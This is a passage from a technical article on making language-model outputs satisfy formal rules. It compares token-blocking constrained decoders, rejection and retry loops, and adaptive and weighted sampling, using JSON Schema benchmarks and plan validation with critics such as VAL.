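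The guarantee requires that some valid text fits within the limit. The backward pass checks this before the model writes anything. The method also works only for rules that a finite automaton can express, and these automata can be large. For SQL, a language for querying databases, Dang and colleagues needed about 32,000 states even with a compact automaton that lets one token lead to several states at once. The ordinary form did not fit in memory.

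A valid text can still be wrong. If the model was about to write 4711, the budget may force it to stop at 47. In the best configuration on the JSON function calls, every output was valid, but only 71.6% named the right function with the right arguments.

### Why blocking changes the proportions

Constrained decoding never has to reject a finished text, but it generally doesn't sample from the target distribution. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Only 1% of the continuations of A are valid, while all continuations of B are. Both first tokens can lead to a valid text, so the software blocks neither.

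| | Starts with A | Starts with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under the model | 90% | 10% |
| Share of continuations that are valid | 1% | 100% |
| Probability of a valid text with this start | 0.9% | 10% |
| Share of valid texts in the target distribution | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| Share of texts returned by token blocking | 90% | 10% |

A plain rejection loop discards 99% of the texts that start with A, so 0.9/10.9, or 8.3%, of the valid texts start with A. Token blocking removes the invalid continuations only after the model has chosen A, so it forces every text that starts with A into the valid 1%.

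In general, let Zᵢ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step i. Token blocking produces a valid text s with probability

μ(s | x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

while the target distribution divides μ(s | x) by the same number for every text. If the invalid continuations of A all go wrong at the second token, the product is 0.01 for texts that start with A and 1 for texts that start with B. Blocking therefore makes A-texts a hundred times as common, relative to B-texts, as they should be.

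This distortion remains even when the decoder accounts for the token budget. In the GUARD experiments, the program that forced "amazing" as the last token in effect did this, and its outputs were far from the target distribution.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same effect harms quality. Under a rule that no word may exceed five letters, a model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. Every permitted continuation then ends the word there, and the model gives each a very low probability.

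### What a prefix checker can and cannot save

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how many calls to the model a prefix checker saves, counting one call per token. The task is to produce one text that satisfies the rule and has positive probability under the model, or to report failure if none exists. Valid texts don't have to appear in the same proportions as they would under the model.

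In the paper's simplest example, a model writes D random bits and only the text of D zeros is valid. Checking complete texts takes D · 2^D calls on average. Tokenwise rejection draws one token, runs the prefix checker on the result and redraws until the checker accepts. This takes an average of two calls per position, or 2D in total. For D = 20, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million. Tokenwise rejection has the same output distribution as token blocking, and therefore the same distortion.

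The knapsack problem is a harder task. Given a list of whole numbers and a target, the model must choose numbers from the list that add up to exactly the target. Checking a complete answer only requires adding the chosen numbers, but finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all such problems. A prefix checker makes generation easy. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 12, it accepts taking 3 because the other numbers can still supply the missing 9. It then rejects taking 5 as well, because the only number left is 9 and the missing amount would be 4. But to give these answers, the checker has to solve a knapsack problem itself. The model is called fewer times because the checker does the hard computation, and counting model calls leaves out the checker's running time.

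In another of their tasks, the difficulty comes from the model. A valid text has D bits and an even number of ones. The model picks the first D − 1 bits at random, then adds a last bit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence. The model can therefore produce only one valid text, and an algorithm can find it only by trying sequences. Botta and colleagues give a lower bound of 2^(D−1) expected calls. This is slightly too high, because trying the sequences in random order without repeats takes about half that many on average, but the growth is still exponential.

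A prefix checker in this sense decides whether some continuation of the text satisfies the rule. This doesn't help when the rule requires D bits with an even number of ones, because every shorter sequence can still be completed correctly. The checker would also have to account for which continuations the model can produce. Token blocking has a milder form of the same weakness whenever the model assigns very low probability to all the permitted tokens.

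### Backtracking with a trained checker

Many rules have no exact prefix checker, so Botta and colleagues also trained approximate ones. Their algorithm samples a token and runs the checker on the text so far. If the checker rejects the text, the algorithm erases the last B tokens, rewrites them by choosing the most probable token each time, and resumes sampling. After Q such rewrites it stops checking, so it can return an invalid text unless the developer adds a final check.

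In the first experiment, a small model had to complete strings of balanced round and square brackets. Square brackets were rare in its training data but common in the test prompts. The checker was a single linear layer applied to the model's internal representation of the text, trained and validated on 882 examples. With Q and B both set to 4, errors on 10,000 new prompts fell from 462 to 200. When the sampler already discarded the least likely tokens, errors fell from 240 to 179. The algorithm had used up its quota of backtracks in all 225 remaining errors that the researchers examined.

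The second experiment used CodeLlama, a seven-billion-parameter model for code, to write test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. The share of requested test cases that were correct and distinct rose from 0.660 to 0.714, with about 3% more model calls. The standard error of the first figure is 0.042 over five runs, so chance could explain the difference. The evidence of improvement is stronger for functions with misleading names, such as an append function called "add", where the share rose from 0.606 to 0.710. A perfect checker reached only 0.719 on the ordinary prompts, which suggests the model was the main limit.

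### Remembering dead ends without changing the proportions

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* combines a prefix checker with a rejection loop, and its outputs follow the target distribution exactly. The first attempt is an ordinary sample from the model. At each position up to the first error, the algorithm then finds every token that could not have led to a valid text and stores it in a tree. It does this even when the attempt succeeds. This takes no further model calls, because the model has already computed the probabilities of these tokens.

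For each stored prefix u, the algorithm keeps a number p_u, the probability that the model would avoid every known dead end if it continued from u. On the next attempt, it draws token a after u with probability

P(a | u) · p_ua / p_u

where ua is the prefix u followed by a. In the example with A and B, suppose again that the invalid texts all go wrong at the token after A. If the first attempt fails, the algorithm stores every invalid token that could follow A, and p_A falls from 1 to 0.01. At the start of the text, p is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The second attempt begins with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or 8.3%, exactly as in the target distribution.

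Token blocking gives the probability of the dead ends to the valid continuations of A, while the adaptive method makes A less likely. At every stage, the adaptive method divides the model's probability for each valid text by the same number, so the relative proportions never change. The acceptance rate never falls, so the chance that K attempts all fail is at most (1 − p)^K, the plain loop's chance of failure. In the example, the plain loop fails five times in a row 56% of the time, while the adaptive loop always succeeds by the second attempt.

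Real rules have dead ends at many positions, so learning them takes longer. One test generated XML files for fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many altered inputs to expose bugs. The method needed 215 attempts to produce 100 valid files, while plain rejection had not produced 100 after 2,000 attempts. An hour of fuzzing with the method's files exercised 9.9% of the tested program's branches, compared with 7.2% for files from token blocking, so in this test the distortion made fuzzing less thorough.

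In a second test, the task was to generate molecules of a given chemical class. The adaptive method took 183 attempts to produce 100 molecules that fitted the grammar, and plain rejection took 793. Token blocking took only 100, but chemistry software could parse just 70% of its molecules, compared with 87% for the adaptive method. In a third test, on writing plans, 66% of attempts with one model and 61% with another satisfied the grammar.

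The method sometimes ran out of attempts. On one SQL task with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no exact method produced 100 valid samples in 2,000 attempts. The figures also include only complete generations, not the time the prefix checker takes to test the whole vocabulary at each position.

### Checking only a few tokens

Testing the whole vocabulary is fast when the specification is a grammar. If the prefix checker is an arbitrary program, such as one that simulates a plan, running it on more than 100,000 tokens at every step is usually too slow. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this by drawing a token from the model's probabilities and checking only that token. If the checker rejects it, the algorithm removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the distribution that blocking every invalid token would give, and the algorithm typically checks only two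 or three tokens per step.

When generating strings to match a complicated pattern, full blocking took 6.91 seconds per string and this method took 0.13 seconds, with about the same accuracy. The method slows down when individual invalid tokens are each at least as likely as all the valid tokens combined, so it is fastest with models whose output already mostly follows the rule.

Up to this point, the method has the same distortion as blocking. Correcting it requires Z, the total probability of the valid tokens at each step, which the algorithm doesn't know because it has not checked them all. It therefore estimates Z. After accepting a token, it continues drawing until it finds a second valid one, which may be the same token again. The estimate is

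(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. The estimate is correct on average. Suppose one valid token has probability 0.2 and one invalid token has 0.8, so Z is 0.2. The algorithm accepts at once in both rounds with probability 0.04, which gives an estimate of 1. It accepts at once and then meets the invalid token with probability 0.16, which gives 0.5. It meets the invalid token first with probability 0.8, which gives 0.1. The average is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.2.

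The estimates serve as weights in a procedure called sequential Monte Carlo. The system writes several texts at once and multiplies each text's weight by its estimate of Z at every step. Occasionally it redraws the set in proportion to the weights, so it copies heavy texts and drops light ones. In the example with A and B, about 900 of 1,000 texts start with A. After the second token, these A-texts have a weight of about 0.01 each, or 9 in total, compared with 100 for the B-texts. After redrawing, about 8.3% of the texts start with A.

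With few texts, the correction is only partial. If the system writes five, all of them start with A 59% of the time, and reweighting cannot then produce a text that starts with B. Even with exact weights, A's share falls only from 90% to about 60%. The procedure approaches the target distribution as the number of texts grows, but it does not guarantee the proportions for any fixed number.

Lipkin and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks, using versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The scores are accuracies, except on the molecule task, where the score measures how similar the molecules are to known drugs.

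| Task | No constraint | Blocking only | Ten complete samples, invalid ones discarded | Five weighted texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to SQL | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 |
| Goals for planning problems | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 |

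The weights helped most with planning goals. On SQL, discarding invalid samples did about as well and took 2.8 seconds instead of 5.3. The weights did not improve the scores on the last two tasks, where the prefix checker was exact. In the other three tasks, the checker accepted some texts that had no valid completion. These scores measure the quality of the outputs, not how closely their proportions match the target.

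### Rules without a usable prefix checker

Every method in this section depends on a prefix checker, which may not exist even when complete texts can be checked. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou et al., 2025), which presents a tool for constraining generated programs, notes that deciding whether a prefix can be completed is undecidable in general, even for rules that are decidable for finished programs. For example, suppose a text must contain a program followed by a number n, such that the program stops within n steps. We can check a complete text by running the program for n steps, but before the number is written, we have to decide whether the program ever stops, and no algorithm can do this for all programs. A token limit makes the number of completions finite, but with 100,000 tokens to choose from, ten remaining positions allow 10^50 completions.

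A prefix checker can still enforce some rules about meaning by considering the set of programs that the prefix could become. In an example from Nagy and colleagues, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total. The prefix "1+2" is acceptable because it may become "1+221", but "1+2+" is not, because the 2 is now final and even. They also enforce type rules for part of the TypeScript programming language. *AGDecode* (2026) translates the rule and the unfinished program into logical formulas and uses a solver to decide whether a valid completion exists.

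When a system can't determine exactly whether a prefix can still be completed into a valid text, a developer can use an approximate checker. If the checker accepts some prefixes that can't be completed, the system needs to check the finished text and may have to abstain. If it rejects some prefixes that could be completed, the system can never produce some valid texts.

For some other rules, a prefix checker is easy to write but rarely blocks anything. If a reply must contain the word "refund", any unfinished reply can still meet the rule, so the checker accepts everything until the token limit is close. No grammar expresses the judgements needed to tell whether a summary is accurate or a reply is harmless. A developer can train a model to score unfinished texts for these qualities, as Botta and colleagues did for code, but the scores can be too high or too low and come with no formal guarantee.

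## JSON schemas: retry loops against constrained decoders

Retry loops and constrained decoders compete most directly on JSON, because many programs that call a language model need data in a fixed layout, exact JSON checkers are free, and the large providers offer built-in constrained decoding. Recent experiments compare the two methods on thousands of real specifications.

### What a schema can require

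JSON Schema is a standard language for describing which JSON texts are acceptable. This schema describes an order:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": {"enum": ["paid", "refunded"]},
    "refund_date": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["status"],
  "if": {"properties": {"status": {"const": "refunded"}}},
  "then": {"required": ["refund_date"]}
}
```

The `enum` rule limits the status to two values. A grammar can easily enforce this by blocking tokens that don't continue "paid" or "refunded". The `if` and `then` lines relate two fields by requiring a refunded order to have a refund date. `{"status": "refunded"}` satisfies the `enum` rule but violates the `if`/`then` rule.

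A grammar can enforce the refund rule by treating paid and refunded orders as separate cases. But if a schema has ten such yes-or-no fields, and the fields that depend on them all come later, the decoder has to keep track of 1,024 combinations. A validator is an ordinary program that reads the finished text, so it only has to check the fields. Barring bugs, it accepts exactly the texts that satisfy the schema, so the retry loop's validity guarantee holds.

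### Coverage on 9,558 schemas

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) compared retry loops with constrained decoding on 9,558 schemas from *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). The schemas come from public code repositories, definitions of functions that models can call, and configuration files. A method covers a schema if it produces a text that validates against the schema, whatever the text contains.

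Lee and his co-authors tested two small commercial models. Each model either used its provider's structured-output mode, which applies constrained decoding in a single attempt, or wrote freely with up to five retries. A retry was either a fresh sample or a new attempt with the validator's error message in the prompt.

| Model and method | Covered at first attempt | Covered after retries | Time per schema |
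| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano, structured output | 50.2% | no retries | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, fresh retries | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano, retries with error message | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, structured output | 77.9% | no retries | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fresh retries | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retries with error message | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

Retrying accounts for the smaller part of the difference. For GPT-5 nano, switching off the constrained decoder raised coverage by 36 points, and the five retries added 8 more. The result therefore mainly reflects the limits of the providers' decoders, which may have improved since 2025.

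### Why decoders lose coverage

Geng and colleagues distinguish two ways a decoder can fail on a schema. It may refuse the schema or crash, or it may accept the schema and then produce an invalid text. The commercial decoders they tested covered few schemas, but their output almost always complied with the ones they accepted. The providers apparently chose to support only the parts of JSON Schema they could enforce reliably. Refusing schemas reduces the delivery probability but doesn't let invalid texts through.

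Lee and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the limits of context-free grammars, citing conditional rules like the one about refunds, numeric ranges and minimum string lengths. The theoretical limit probably matters less than this suggests. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, points out that the formalisms behind constrained decoding can express string lengths, and a finite automaton can check whether a whole number lies in a given range. A context-free grammar cannot require two fields to contain the same text of any length, but JSON Schema has no keyword for that rule either.

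The more common obstacles are practical. A single token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field, so tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar. Complicated patterns can produce automata too large to use. Some decoders also don't support features that a grammar could express, such as a choice between several sub-schemas. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, the open-source decoder Outlines often took 40 seconds to 10 minutes to process limits on list length, and they counted anything over 40 seconds as a failure.

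The best constrained decoder that Geng and colleagues tested supported twice as many real JSON schemas as the worst. A decoder may also accept a schema but enforce only part of it, so a developer should still check the finished text against the full schema with a validator.

### Fresh retries and retries with the error message

Showing the model the error message made little difference over the whole benchmark, but it helped on some collections. The results by collection are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the GitHub schemas grouped by size.

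| Collection | Structured output | Fresh retries | Retries with error message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calls | 97.1% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Kubernetes configuration | 88.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GitHub, easy | 89.0% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| GitHub, medium | 75.7% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| GitHub, hard | 44.5% | 87.9% | 94.2% |
| GitHub, ultra | 16.5% | 87.2% | 93.3% |

In the two hardest groups, the error message roughly halved the share of schemas that still failed. With GPT-5 nano, failures in the hard group similarly fell from 8.3% to 4.5%. In the easier groups, fresh retries already solved nearly all the schemas.

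Giving the model the error message helps most on large schemas, probably because a fresh retry has to get every field right again, while the message shows which field to fix. This feedback also reduced GPT-5 nano's average time from 4.1 to 3.6 seconds.

### Why some schemas fail six times

GPT-5 nano failed all six attempts on about 6% of the 9,558 schemas, or more than 550. If every schema had the same 86% chance of success on each attempt, the probability of six failures would be 0.14^6, or about 0.0008%, and we would expect no schemas to fail all six. About 43% of the schemas that failed the first attempt also failed all five retries, which corresponds to a success rate of only 16% per retry.

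The success rate must differ between schemas, as in the earlier example of easy and impossible inputs. The figures are consistent with the model never succeeding on 6% of the schemas and succeeding 91.5% of the time on the others, in which case further retries would achieve nothing. Success rates could also vary smoothly between schemas (following a beta distribution), in which case six more attempts would reduce the failures to about 4.5%. Either way, the developer gains little by allowing more retries.

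A schema can have a low success rate because it gives the model many chances to make a mistake. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,695 requests that users of a web-scraping library sent to language models, mostly GPT-4o mini. Overall, 96.5% of the responses matched their schemas, but the share fell to about 65% for schemas with 200 or more keys and to 20% for those nested seven or more levels deep.

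Retrying from scratch quickly fixes occasional errors. Suppose a model fills in each of 200 fields correctly with probability 99.8%, independently of the others. The whole record is then valid 67% of the time, and the chance of six failures in a row is about 0.1%. The model would have at least a 50% chance of failing six times in a row only if it produced a valid record less than 11% of the time.

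A repeated mistake explains such low rates more easily. If the model strongly prefers to write a price as "4.98" in quotation marks where the schema requires a number, most samples will contain the same error. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, sampled small models three times at each of three temperatures and found that their format failures were stable. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, asked models for random draws, such as a number from a given distribution, and found that many kept returning values from a narrow range even at temperature 1. That test did not involve JSON errors, but it suggests that resampling may explore fewer alternatives than a developer expects.

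### Errors hidden behind formatting

The benchmark records which schemas fail but not which rules the outputs break. Verma recorded the broken rules for nine OpenAI and Anthropic models whose outputs had to satisfy schemas written in Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types and custom rules. In each run, the model identified the people or things involved in a question, gathered facts about them, and wrote the answer. The prompt contained the schema, and the model could retry each of the three steps up to three times with the error message appended.

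Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of these failures, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the other models. Haiku failed on 66% of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.5%. Retries succeeded in 679 of the 704 cases where the first attempt at a step failed, and 948 of the 973 runs completed all three steps.

The most common failure was a code fence, the row of three backticks that chat models often put before and after code. The prompt forbade code fences, but all 475 of Haiku's first attempts began with one. The parser stopped at the fence and reported malformed JSON. When Verma removed the fences from the 681 outputs that had them, only 48% were valid. The others broke another rule, usually a limit on the length of a field. The parser had stopped before checking those rules.

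These hidden errors used up retries. Haiku failed all four attempts at 24 steps, and the same field was too long each time. In 23 of these steps, the first two outputs had fences, so both error messages reported only malformed JSON. The third output had no fence, so its error message reported that the field was too long. Haiku then had only one of its three retries left to fix the length.

Verma suggests removing the fence before validating, so that the error message covers the remaining violations. This would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, but he didn't test whether it would have saved any of the failed steps. A loop that does this must also return the text without the fence.

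A precise error message doesn't guarantee a repair. The prompt omitted one rule, about the format of the identifiers that the model cites in its answer, so a model could learn of it only from an error message. Nearly all answers obeyed the rule anyway, because the identifiers in the prompt already had the right format, but four attempts broke it. Three of these were by GPT-4o mini in a single step, which ran out of retries even though each error message contained the required pattern.

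Every retry included the error message, so the study cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of trying again. For Haiku, most of the improvement probably came from the message, because Verma ran it at temperature 0, where a retry without the message would mostly have repeated the same output.

Some failures were caused by the schema's length limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts, 18 of them because a text was too long, often by less than 10%. All 18 passed when Verma checked the same outputs against a schema with higher limits. A text of 260 characters is invalid if a database column holds only 250, but if the developer picked 250 arbitrarily, the checker wrongly rejects the text and the loop retries unnecessarily.

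### Large schemas and rejected schemas

Routine schemas cause fewer problems than these. The 2026 paper *Constraint-First Reasoning* describes a mathematics problem-solving method whose first stage produces JSON, and reports malformed output in 3.2% of calls. A program recovered the key fields in three quarters of those cases, so 0.8% of all calls needed the fallback.

Long documents with large schemas are at the other extreme. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave six models 35 PDF documents and five schemas. With the schema in the prompt and one attempt per document, 107 of 210 outputs were valid. With the providers' structured-output modes, only 77 were valid.

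The résumé schema accounts for 26 of the 30 lost outputs. All three providers rejected it, though it had produced 26 valid outputs out of 42 when it was in the prompt. The benchmark has only five schemas, so a single rejection has a large effect on the total, but a developer who needs that schema still gets no output from the decoder.

Neither method produced any valid output for a 369-field schema for company financial reports. Many of the failures in prompt mode were minor. Across all the schemas, 31 outputs had a comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON forbids, and a retry might have fixed some of these. Claude models also rejected all ten credit agreements because the documents exceeded a 100-page limit, and identical retries would not change that.

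In this benchmark, structured output raised GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers, which require long lists of citations, from 6% to 51%. The average over all schemas obscures both this gain and the rejection of the résumé schema.

### When a decoder is the better choice

A decoder that supports the schema needs one pass, and its running time is easier to predict than a loop's. On function-call schemas, both models that Lee and colleagues tested reached 97% coverage with structured output, less than two percentage points below their coverage with retry loops. The benchmark counts every schema equally, so a company that mainly uses simple function calls would see a much smaller difference than the overall figures suggest. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports in its abstract that the loop adds one to three seconds per schema, which may be too slow for an interactive application.

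Constrained decoders help most when a model makes the same format mistake every time. Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 79% to 100% of their outputs were valid. With either of two decoders, XGrammar or Outlines, all of them were. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took two to five seconds on average to prepare one.

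A constrained decoder can even save time. If a schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of a required field, the software can insert it without running the model. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the decoder Guidance used this technique to cut the time per token on function calls from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds. For other implementations, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured response times 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as for free text.

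Galeone and colleagues also found that a better prompt can remove some failures without a constrained decoder. GPT-4o solved 95.7% of a set of arithmetic problems under a simple JSON prompt, but it put a code fence around every output, so none could be parsed. After another model rewrote the prompt over several rounds, 95.2% of the outputs were both correct and valid. A developer can find such a fault with a few test calls, whereas a retry loop at temperature 0 might abstain on every input.

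The methods also combine well. The decoder can handle the schemas it supports while a full validator checks its output, and the retry loop can handle the other schemas. Verma argues that a validation loop is still needed with a decoder, because JSON Schema can't express custom rules such as "the main entity must be one of the listed entities".

### Valid JSON with the wrong content

A JSON object can satisfy its schema and still be wrong. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid, both with the schema only in the prompt and with constrained decoding, but the share that was correct was 91.5% with the prompt alone and 48% with constrained decoding. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the output specified 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

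Ray also tested three small models on puzzles such as two-step arithmetic. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the correct unconstrained answers were in objects that software could not use. The share of answers that were both correct and usable was 12.0% without the constraint and 11.0% with it. One of the three models gave more correct answers with the constraint.

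Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that the decoder usually doesn't cause such losses. Token blocking only divides a valid text's probability by numbers that are at most 1, so no valid text becomes less likely. If the correct answer satisfies the schema, a single constrained attempt is therefore at least as likely to produce it as a single unconstrained one. The proof assumes that both attempts have the same prompt and preceding reasoning, and that an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

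Experiments on open models from four families supported this. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several names. It reasoned freely, and then a second model extracted the answer. With the same prompt and reasoning, constraining the extracted answer raised accuracy for all six models compared, for example from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Nguyen and colleagues trace most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in the prompt and output format. In particular, a schema with room only for the answer prevents the model from working through the problem first.

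The proof makes Ray's calendar result puzzling. All 200 unconstrained outputs were already valid, so a decoder that enforced the same rule on the same prompt would have had almost nothing to block. Probably either the decoder required something the validator did not, such as a certain field order or spacing, or the two prompts differed. Oddly, 102 of the 104 wrong entries had only the duration wrong. Whatever the cause, a developer who switches on structured output may have the same problem, so it is worth comparing the content of the outputs before and after.

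The proof also doesn't show that a constrained decoder gives more correct answers than a retry loop, because it compares one constrained attempt with one free attempt, which may be invalid. In the earlier example of texts that start with A or B, token blocking returns a text starting with B 10% of the time, the same as a single free attempt, while a retry loop returns one 91.7% of the time. The loop therefore gives more correct answers than token blocking if the correct answers start with B, and fewer if they start with A.

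A retry loop alone cannot catch content that is valid but wrong. It stops at the first text the validator accepts, so it would have returned the 180-minute meeting without retrying. Ray notes that retries help with invalid JSON but not with wrong answers that fit the schema.

A stricter checker can catch some of these errors. One of Chavan's tasks required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model made only the search call, and the decoder allowed this because the schema required at least one call rather than at least two. But another model made both calls and sent an email that read only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which satisfies any simple rule about the number of calls and the presence of a message.

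In other cases, checking the missing rule requires a separate program. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) examined electronic circuits that GPT-4o mini had written as JSON. Only 2% failed the schema, but a circuit can match the schema and still have a short-circuited power source or no connection to ground. Ordinary schema constraints do not cover these faults, which depend on how the components are connected. A program that analyses the circuit can detect them, and a retry loop can use it alongside the schema validator.

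## Plans checked by an external validator

A plan is a sequence of actions that should turn a starting situation into a desired one. Planning researchers often describe such tasks in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language). A PDDL description gives each possible action preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which hold after it. A validator such as VAL checks a plan by simulating it. For each action, it tests the preconditions and applies the effects, and after the last action it tests whether the goal holds. This takes a single pass through the plan's steps, even when finding the plan takes an enormous search.

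Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop based on this difference, called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics test correctness, for example by running VAL. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and may themselves be language models. If any hard critic rejects the plan, a controller program adds the objections to the model's next prompt. The hard critics alone guarantee that an accepted plan is valid, but the probability of getting one depends on the model.

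### A rejected plan and a repaired one

In the toy domain Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) includes a task that starts with an orange block on a yellow block on a red block, and a blue block beside them on the table. The goal has three conditions: red is on orange, blue is on red, and yellow is on blue.

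One faulty plan for this task has ten steps. The first four move the orange and yellow blocks to the table. The other six put blue on red, orange on blue and yellow on orange. The hand can carry out every step, but only one of the three goal conditions holds at the end, so a validator rejects the plan and reports that red is not on orange and yellow is not on blue.

With these objections in the prompt, a model could keep the first four steps and replace the rest. The repaired plan picks up red and stacks it on orange, then blue on red, then yellow on blue. The validator simulates the whole plan again and accepts it.

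A plan can also fail partway. If the faulty plan had left out the second step, which puts the orange block down, the hand would still be holding it when it had to lift the yellow one. The validator would then report the lifting step and its unmet precondition.

### Travel planning in 2024

In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark. One request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person, with a budget of $1,400. The prompt contained all the flights, restaurants and rooms the model needed, so it did not have to search.

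A format critic first checked that the plan was valid JSON with every required field. Hard critics then checked the budget, room type, cuisine and transport. Commonsense critics checked, for example, that the itinerary was complete, used only places in the data and did not repeat restaurants. The loop stopped when all critics accepted the plan or after ten rounds.

The loop raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. With the loop, GPT-4-Turbo produced a plan that passed every check for 37 of the 180 requests, compared with 8 without it, and no acceptable plan for the other 143. The critics applied the benchmark's scoring rules, so any plan they accepted was guaranteed to pass the benchmark.

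The study also reports a "delivery rate" of 100% for this loop, but that figure counts every plan the model submitted, including rejected ones. A travel service that returned the last plan after ten rejections would give 79% of its customers a plan that breaks at least one rule.

The same group at Arizona State University extended the test to newer models in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o's success rate on the travel requests rose from 8.3% to 23.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 4.4% to 25%. The paper includes the prompt sent after the first plan for the Myrtle Beach trip was rejected. It repeated the instructions, the travel data and the request, then gave the rejected itinerary and two objections, and asked for a corrected plan. The objections were that the chosen room required a longer stay and that the breakfast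 on day three was invalid or missing from the data.

The loop did better on easier tasks. GPT-4o's success rate in finding a meeting time that suited everyone rose from 56% to 83%. But on 200 trips through ten cities, its number of valid plans rose only from zero to six.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer, deliver many more plans. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested two early ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in the same kind of loop. The researchers allowed up to ten rounds for each task set and stopped earlier if progress levelled off or the cost grew too high.

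| Task | o1-preview, one attempt | o1-preview, loop | o1-mini, one attempt | o1-mini, loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel requests | 10% | 65% | 1.7% | 41.1% |
| Blocksworld, at least 20 steps | 24% | 98% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 1% | 3.5% |

Running o1-preview on the 180 travel requests cost $68 without the loop and $432 with it, but the cost per valid plan hardly changed, going from about $3.80 to $3.70. The loop also identifies which plans are valid, which a single unchecked attempt doesn't.

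Later models often succeed on the first attempt. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with newer models) gave each model one attempt at 360 new PDDL tasks and checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. Some of these tasks involve hundreds of blocks, whereas a widely used older test set has at most five.

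When the researchers replaced meaningful names with random strings, Gemini solved 231 tasks and GPT-5 solved 152. The claim that language models can't plan therefore no longer holds for the strongest models. But Gemini produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 original tasks, so a system that uses it still needs a validator. The study did not retry failures, so it doesn't show how many of those 115 tasks Gemini would solve with repeated attempts.

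Travel planning remains hard when the model has to find the information itself. *VeriTrip* (2026) tested models including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on planning trips from open web sources. All of them fulfilled the user's wishes much less well on complex requests than on simple ones.

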